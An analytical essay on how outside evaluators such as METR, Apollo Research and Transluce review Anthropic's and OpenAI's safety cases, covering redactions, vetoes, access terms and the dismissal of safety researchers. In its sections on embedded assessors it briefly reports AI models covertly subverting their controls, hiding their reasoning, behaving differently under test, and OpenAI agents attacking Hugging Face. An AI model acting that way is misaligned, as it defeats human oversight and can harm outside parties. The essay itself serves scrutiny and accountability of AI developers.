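The third review, in May 2026, was the first in which METR found that Anthropic had not made its case. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate research in important fields and was not very close to doing so. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met that threshold.

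METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey form and on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with respondents. The lowest answer on the form was a below-50% chance of such a replacement, so Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. Five employees had first given a higher answer. Three of them thought the replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

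METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had a veto over what METR published but removed nothing. The form and the follow-up conversations were private, so an outsider with only the risk report could not have found most of these faults.

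### Who decides what readers see

Anthropic proposes the cuts to its own report, supplies replacement text and gives a public reason for each. In the first two reviews METR judged them by four criteria:

- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether METR accepted the stated reason
- whether the cut struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing material bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report

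Anthropic must give reasons for its redactions, so METR can dispute them. The company cut five passages from its Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety cut also protected the company's own security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are minor, but making them required access to the full text.

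If METR and Anthropic disagree about a cut, Anthropic decides, and METR's accounts of the process mention no outside arbiter. METR can object publicly as long as it reveals nothing confidential.

Anthropic had more control over METR's own text. In the pilot, METR relied on an informal understanding like the one it had with OpenAI. By March 2026 it also had a notice right, which it used to disclose that it had reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and that no major conclusion depended on the missing details.

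The notice right did not help if Anthropic vetoed the whole review. METR had a partial remedy because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly, at any stage, that a review was under way. If METR had announced a review that never appeared, readers could have asked why, as they can when a registered clinical trial has no results. METR regarded the veto as a feature of the pilot stage and wanted to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

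The notices also did not cover anything that Anthropic had never put in its report. For Opus 4.6, METR did not assess whether the company should have published what it sent in private messages. The section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evaluations, monitoring and survey answers. A developer could avoid redactions entirely by writing a thin report and sending everything else privately. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this, but readers of a report with no redactions may still not have seen the evidence behind it.

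### Why METR published two versions

METR shows Anthropic a draft of its criticisms, and Anthropic often revises its report in response. During the pilot, METR's list of issues shrank from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor, some of which were new. METR published only the final list.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6. The first covers the report METR received on 11 February, and the second covers the revised report it received on 3 March. Anthropic's changes led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues from the second review. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

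In the original version of its review of automated research, METR (2026) treated the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. In the main text of the updated version, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, because it expected the company to correct the count. The updated version mentions the error only in a footnote and an appendix. Someone who read only the updated summary would think Anthropic had reported its survey accurately from the start.

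Publishing both the original and updated reviews lets Anthropic benefit from the corrections while showing readers that it needed them. If only the updated review were published, a developer could submit a careless draft, let the evaluator find the mistakes and receive a favourable review of the corrected text. METR wrote the updated reviews before Anthropic had published its changes, and promised a further review if the final wording differed in ways that affected its opinion.

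### October 2026: a harsh review under a veto

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In it the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

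METR followed on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

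This agreement is weak. Models gain capabilities quickly, so a conclusion that depends on one model's limits may not hold for the next model. If a reviewer might well have missed a higher risk, its failure to find one should reassure readers only a little.

The reviewers also disclosed that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to believe that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Ordinarily, reviewers would state only that something was missing and whether it affected the conclusions. Here they also gave the direction of the effect, so readers of the public report know to lower their opinion of the monitoring.

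But readers don't know by how much, because they cannot see how many examples there were, how serious they were, or whether Anthropic has since fixed the weaknesses. They also cannot check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly. Jurkovic and colleagues were limited too, because they worked only from the internal report and could not search Anthropic's records for any worse examples that its staff had left out.

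Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, the reviewers made minor clarifications and improved a point of method, but changed no conclusions. This is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, because METR's review criticised Anthropic's whole case for safety. However, Anthropic had announced five days earlier that it was giving METR much greater access and that METR would publish its results, so blocking a critical review that week would have been very embarrassing. METR also still agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if METR had found that it was high.

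The review appeared more than nine weeks after the report it criticised. No reprisal against METR is publicly known, and Anthropic had continued to expand METR's access after the unfavourable review in May.

### November 2026: conclusions without most of the evidence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" under the new arrangement. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would see the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

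METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could now redact any non-public information, but METR kept its right to give notice of redactions. The report opens with that notice, in which METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table goes well beyond the notices in METR's earlier reviews.

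Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment also let readers compare Anthropic's public and private wording. In its August public report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate but gave readers a calmer impression than the private one would have.

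METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is stronger here than in most disputes over confidentiality, because evidence of what speeds up AI research may also show competitors how to do it. That reason justifies hiding the methods, but it less clearly justifies hiding so much of the evidence for how large the speed-up was. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic could have disclosed more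 of that evidence without revealing the methods. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without anyone publishing the secrets.

### What METR asks for, and what it has to trust

Six weeks before that assessment, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and other developers can copy safety practices that work. The November assessment fell short of this standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The assessment also exposed a difficulty with the argument, since developers can also learn from published evidence how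 to build more powerful models faster.

METR's own requirements are to control its methods and conclusions, to limit developers to redacting non-public information, and to tell readers when a redaction matters. It also refuses payment from the companies it evaluates. In late 2025, METR (2025) was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including regular risk assessment. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial test, but a team that works through a company's internal systems cannot be fully independent of it operationally.

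METR's personal ties to AI companies are a separate concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Social ties could well soften a judgement without anyone intending it. The October review is some evidence that they had not softened METR's judgement much, although readers cannot know what a reviewer without such ties would have written from the same material.

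After the pilot, METR identified a more basic weakness in its own review. It had relied on Anthropic to answer many of its questions in good faith, and its practices would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. Employee-like access reduces this problem because METR can compare managers' claims with internal records and researchers' accounts. But Anthropic could still decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, so some of the problem remains.

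Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. A notice right covers deleted passages, but it may not cover an investigation that the company ends early. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw without public notice. A similar term in an agreement for embedded evaluators would let a developer stop an investigation that had begun to find problems, and readers would never learn about them.

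## OpenAI's embedded assessors: the terms of November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, external evaluators whose staff work inside a developer's offices and systems for a set period. A year earlier, OpenAI had published excerpts from contracts, one of which required its own terms to be kept confidential. But two of the new assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their main conditions before they had anything to report. Readers therefore know that the work is under way and can ask what happened if no report appears.

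### The pledges of September 2026

Outside testers used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

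After details of that attack became public, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the Accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This requires much less than Altman promised, since a company could partner with an evaluator and show it very little. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

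On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The principles use two definitions, which Constantin explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should state its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the stated conditions and whether training rewarded deception. Developers would have time to fix the problems found before publication and could request redactions.

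### What each assessor may examine

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
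| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
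| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by analysing the inside of the model | The models' internal workings, which it studies with its own software |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment but has not yet settled the details with OpenAI. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to carry out a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

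METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within its one training run. This freedom is valuable because an evaluator that only answers the company's questions may never find a problem the company has overlooked. However, METR cannot investigate a worrying pattern in another model without a new agreement.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire reports no serious problem, that is very weak evidence that none exists, since telling the public about problems is not its main task.

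### Pay, staff and conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR takes no payment either.

Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them on security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest grounds. A company needs some check on outsiders who get access to its most sensitive systems, and naming the grounds makes it harder to exclude a researcher merely for being a critic. Conflict of interest is the easiest ground to stretch, because a company could describe past public criticism as a conflict. Transluce plans to report which of its access requests OpenAI declined. An anonymized list of the staff OpenAI rejected would also be useful.

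OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually requires an assessor to wait before going to work for the company they assessed. The VIGOR trial shows why such a rule is needed. The chair of its safety board agreed to advise Merck while the trial was still running.

A rule about individuals may not cover the sale of a whole organisation. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But the prospect of a sale that large could influence an assessor far more than any fee, so a conflict policy should require both sides to disclose takeover talks.

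### What OpenAI may remove or delay

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is about as broad as Anthropic's right over METR's November assessment.

Apollo's terms also say that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can cite this written standard if OpenAI objects to a damaging result. The 2025 excerpts did not include one.

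It will be hard to enforce, though, because a company can usually give a permitted reason instead of the forbidden one. Suppose Apollo finds that one training method taught a model to hide its reasoning in 8% of trials. OpenAI could object that the figure would reveal to competitors how well the method works. That might be true, but it might also be a pretext. One test is whether OpenAI would also have removed a figure of 0%. If the company has published favourable figures of the same kind, perhaps in a system card, it can hardly argue that unfavourable ones are trade secrets.

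Even if both sides apply the rule honestly, it protects conclusions more than evidence. Apollo could report that training had encouraged deception while OpenAI removed every transcript that supported the finding, and readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement.

Both assessors can tell readers about redactions, but they describe that right differently. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted our conclusions". Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The difference matters when an assessor has seen all the evidence but cannot publish it. The restriction would not change the assessor's conclusion, so on a narrow reading Transluce would have nothing to disclose, while Apollo could tell readers that they can no longer check the work.

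In its September principles, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication, which is a separate matter from redaction. The November protocols include what it calls responsible disclosure periods. A delay makes sense when an assessor has found a way around a safeguard. The case for one is much weaker when an assessor has found that OpenAI's tests miss deception, because that gives an attacker little to exploit. Either delay needs a fixed end date, because if publication had to wait until OpenAI considered the problem fixed, a problem nobody knew how to fix could stay secret indefinitely.

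Readers should also be able to tell that a fault existed, even after OpenAI has repaired it. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports served this purpose. An embedded assessor could do the same in a sentence or two by giving the dates when it reported the fault and when OpenAI fixed it.

### Who decides when they disagree

Transluce sets out a procedure for disputes about access, redactions and other conditions. It first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access.

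It is less clear whether Transluce can refuse a redaction. OpenAI may only "request" one, but Transluce lists redaction as one of two important restrictions on its editorial control, and a request it could freely refuse would hardly be a restriction. A refusal would probably start the escalation procedure, which ends with the committee. The procedure has no outside arbitrator and no equivalent of the independent chair that the model charter for data monitoring committees suggests for a joint meeting with the sponsor.

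How fair this is depends largely on the committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board body, chaired by Zico Kolter, that oversees critical safety and security measures in model development and deployment. Its members also have a legal reason to take a warning seriously. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

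However, a dispute about whether to publish a finding might not count as a safety decision. OpenAI could present it as a trade-secret issue, and directors might then feel free to consider the commercial damage. A better agreement would require the committee to treat a dispute over an assessor's findings as a safety matter.

OpenAI's committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This gives Transluce a named recipient who can act on bad news, whereas the recipient in the AstraZeneca trial was a government official who was free to speak publicly. The committee can question managers about a finding, but if it decides to do nothing, the public may never learn that it had a decision to make.

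Transluce might also be unable to prove what it had found if OpenAI ended the pilot early. Its staff work on site with devices that OpenAI provides, so they would probably have to leave the records behind, whereas James Kahn had kept a copy of most of the Remune data. Transluce could still announce that the pilot had ended and say whom it had warned.

### When the worst finding concerns an unreleased model

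The other restriction on Transluce's report is stricter than redaction, because it bars all results about internal-only models, meaning those that OpenAI uses itself but has not released. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but its public report will cover only released ones.

Suppose an assessor finds that OpenAI's tests miss 5% of the deceptive answers from a released model and 40% of those from an internal one. Readers would see only the 5% and might reasonably conclude that the tests work well, even though the more relevant 40% figure suggests that the tests are failing on the models OpenAI will release next.

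Transluce could still include the 40% figure in the unredacted findings for the committee and press the committee to act. It could also state publicly that it had examined an internal model and was not allowed to publish the results, since it has already disclosed both facts. It might be able to add a notice that this restriction affected its conclusions. But if every result for the released models was good, readers would guess from the notice that the internal model had done badly, and OpenAI could object that the notice disclosed a result. That dispute would go through the same escalation procedure.

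Waiting for the model's release might also work if the new ban ends then, as the restriction in one of the 2025 excerpts did. But if OpenAI released a later version instead, the tested one might stay internal permanently.

Transluce has already announced that OpenAI has at least one unreleased model, so OpenAI cannot need the ban to hide that. OpenAI might still have reason to keep the model's name, size and capabilities secret, but that does not obviously justify withholding how often its tests failed to detect that the model was lying. An internal model can also harm outsiders before its release, as Apollo argues in discussing the Hugging Face attack.

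Apollo must have somewhat different terms. One of its questions is whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and it plans to publish a report that covers internal deployment. It could hardly write that report under a complete ban on results about internal models. OpenAI still has the right to request redactions, so Apollo may be able to publish a conclusion about an unreleased model without most of the details.

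### When OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said

Apollo may talk to some of OpenAI's staff, but it can publish information based on those conversations only if it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

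An engineer might mention to Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo would then ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can report it. If not, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records, and if it finds one, it no longer needs the engineer's word. The conversation was then useful mainly for showing Apollo where to look. If those records lie outside Apollo's agreed access, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant.

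Some rule like this is reasonable, because an employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work, and an attestation commits the company to a statement it can later be blamed for. But the rule also weakens one of the best uses of interviews, checking a company's official answers, as METR did in its pilot with Anthropic. With attestation, whether the public hears what an employee told the assessor depends on the company's official answer.

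How much readers can infer from a refusal depends on how selectively OpenAI refuses. Suppose Apollo requests 100 attestations, of which ten concern statements that are true and damaging and 90 concern statements that are harmless, mistaken or properly secret. If OpenAI declines eight of the first group and 18 of the second, eight of the 26 refusals conceal something damaging, so a refusal raises the probability that a statement is true and damaging from 10% to 31%. If OpenAI instead declined all 100 as a matter of policy, the probability would stay at 10% and readers would learn nothing from any single refusal. Apollo should therefore publish how many attestations it requested as well as how many OpenAI declined.

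Some of what employees know will never reach Apollo. OpenAI has pre-approved certain staff to talk to the team. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who isn't pre-approved could not confidentially tell Apollo bad news about a manager's project. Staff also had reason to be cautious because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

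### Apollo's principles and "meta-transparency"

Apollo regards its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its own work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". It is broader than an ordinary notice right, which covers material the company removed from a report, because it also covers records the assessor never saw and questions it could not answer. Apollo's two reports will list those questions.

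Transluce has similar freedom. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

The idea fits the method Apollo Research had proposed six weeks earlier in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo says embedded evaluation could achieve very little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Its remedy begins with a design in which the developer states its safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, and the public sees the outcome. Apollo borrowed many of the principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls them a minimal starting point.

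The pilot follows this design. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

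Publishing the claims first has much the same benefit as registering a clinical trial's main outcome in advance. If Apollo's report dealt with only three of the four claims, readers would notice. OpenAI also cannot replace a claim that failed with an easier one and present it as the original. However, a developer can choose claims that it expects to pass testing. A company that never claims to monitor all of its internal agents cannot fail a test of that claim, so an assessor needs the right to report that an important claim is missing.

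Three of these claims are also much easier to disprove than to prove, because they assert that something does not happen. One clear attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third. Finding no attempts supports it only in proportion to how much Apollo has examined. If Apollo checked 10,000 internal sessions chosen at random and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, using the standard 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 300 attempts. The calculation would not hold if OpenAI chose the sessions, since it might have left out the worst cases.

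A serious problem found by a narrow investigation is therefore still a serious problem, but if such an investigation finds nothing, the public may learn very little from the result. Meta-transparency lets Apollo explain why.

### Does the access match the pledge?

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo had said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Both went ahead anyway, and Transluce calls its pilot a first step.

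Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. This is a serious omission because messages can reveal what formal records of a company's decisions may not, such as who objected and which problems people had stopped mentioning in official reports. An ordinary employee can read many such messages and ask a colleague what they meant.

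OpenAI's replies are a better defence of the programme than of the company's claim to have kept the pledge. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing its safety claims. A spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

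Starting with a limited pilot is reasonable when a company has never let outsiders this far into its systems. The lack of an industry standard is a weaker excuse, because Altman had supplied a standard himself by comparing the evaluators with employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not met Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to meeting it.

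In early December Apollo used its freedom to criticise the conditions. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes calls this a narrowing of the pilot, but it is unclear whether OpenAI reduced the scope after signing or had always meant it to be narrow. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and described access in detail only for the first, so Meinke's complaint may not apply to the whole four months.

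Apollo has publicly criticised the limits on its work while still working inside OpenAI. The same criticism could have breached the 2025 contract, which made its own terms confidential. No retaliation against Apollo has become public, but its complaints were about access, and OpenAI has yet to face a damaging finding about its models under these agreements. By 4 December, none of the four pilots had produced a report, and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun.

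Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. If it can't, its report will most likely leave some of OpenAI's claims neither verified nor refuted. OpenAI could then truthfully announce that outside assessors had found no evidence against those claims, and readers would learn how little that meant only from Apollo's account of its limits.

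## Employees who speak to outside evaluators

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers that OpenAI removed something from their reports, but not about a problem that an OpenAI engineer was afraid to mention. Test records rarely show who objected to a decision or which warnings a manager set aside, so evaluators have to learn much of this from the developer's staff. Those employees typically sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, must follow company policies on handling information, and may face another agreement when they leave. In the earlier calculation, fear among employees lowers the chance that an evaluator detects a problem.

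### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which an employee gives up legal claims. The release barred them from ever disparaging the company or acknowledging that the release existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

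Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, though Vox then found his signature on company documents that authorised it. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause was mutual.

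In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements and pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, a role that an external evaluator could fill.

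In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC rewards for tips. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' legal rights and that it had already dropped non-disparagement terms from its departure process. A year later the SEC had announced no action over the complaint.

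### What METR's founder had signed

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, which tested OpenAI's models. She disclosed in an online comment that she had signed the general release when she left OpenAI. She had therefore promised not to disparage the company, and readers of METR's early work had no way of knowing this.

She had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause. When she signed, she assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue her for saying something true. She did not recall the threat of a financial penalty affecting her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and would have sold it sooner if the company had allowed sales more often.

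Barnes thought the agreement had probably also affected her because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that developers would trust her with confidential information. Even a clause that no court would enforce can therefore restrain evaluators, who need that reputation to do their job and have more to lose than most people by breaking a promise that may not be binding.

OpenAI's retreat also left her position unclear. The company emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause and one other provision, but the agreement required both sides to sign any change. An employee who wanted to rely on the release would have needed a countersigned copy.

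Barnes considered confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle than non-disparagement clauses. Criticism based on something an employee saw inside the company already breaches the confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism drawn from public information. If she is right, the non-disparagement clauses OpenAI gave up in 2024 were the less important restriction. Developers can also put informal pressure on a critic by collaborating less eagerly, enforcing confidentiality more strictly, or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

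She wanted developers to clearly protect employees who report safety concerns, even when the report requires disclosing confidential information. She also liked a proposal for companies to mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability level, and let employees anonymously attach public corrections. An evaluator could start with those corrections when deciding what to investigate.

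### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR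 or the Hugging Face investigation, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no further details. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.

Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. According to the joint letter that the three published on 8 October, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

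Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

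The dismissed employees addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, which they said had undermined their work. They feared that their dismissals would frighten colleagues and give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

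OpenAI's general explanation is compatible with the specific reasons that Korbak and Wang say they heard, because a policy on sensitive information could cover both an email inbox and messages to METR. The accounts do conflict on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, whereas Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies that were in force that summer.

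Later reports added details but did not resolve the dispute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers, who denied wrongdoing, of passing model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are a common precaution against hackers, but they destroy the record that could show whether a conversation was harmless. Some of the contact may have been official, given Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation.

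OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. But the public still doesn't know what the three shared, whether any of it was confidential, which rule each of them broke, or whether OpenAI would have treated someone who worked on another subject differently for the same conduct. No suppressed finding about a model is known to have led to the dismissals.

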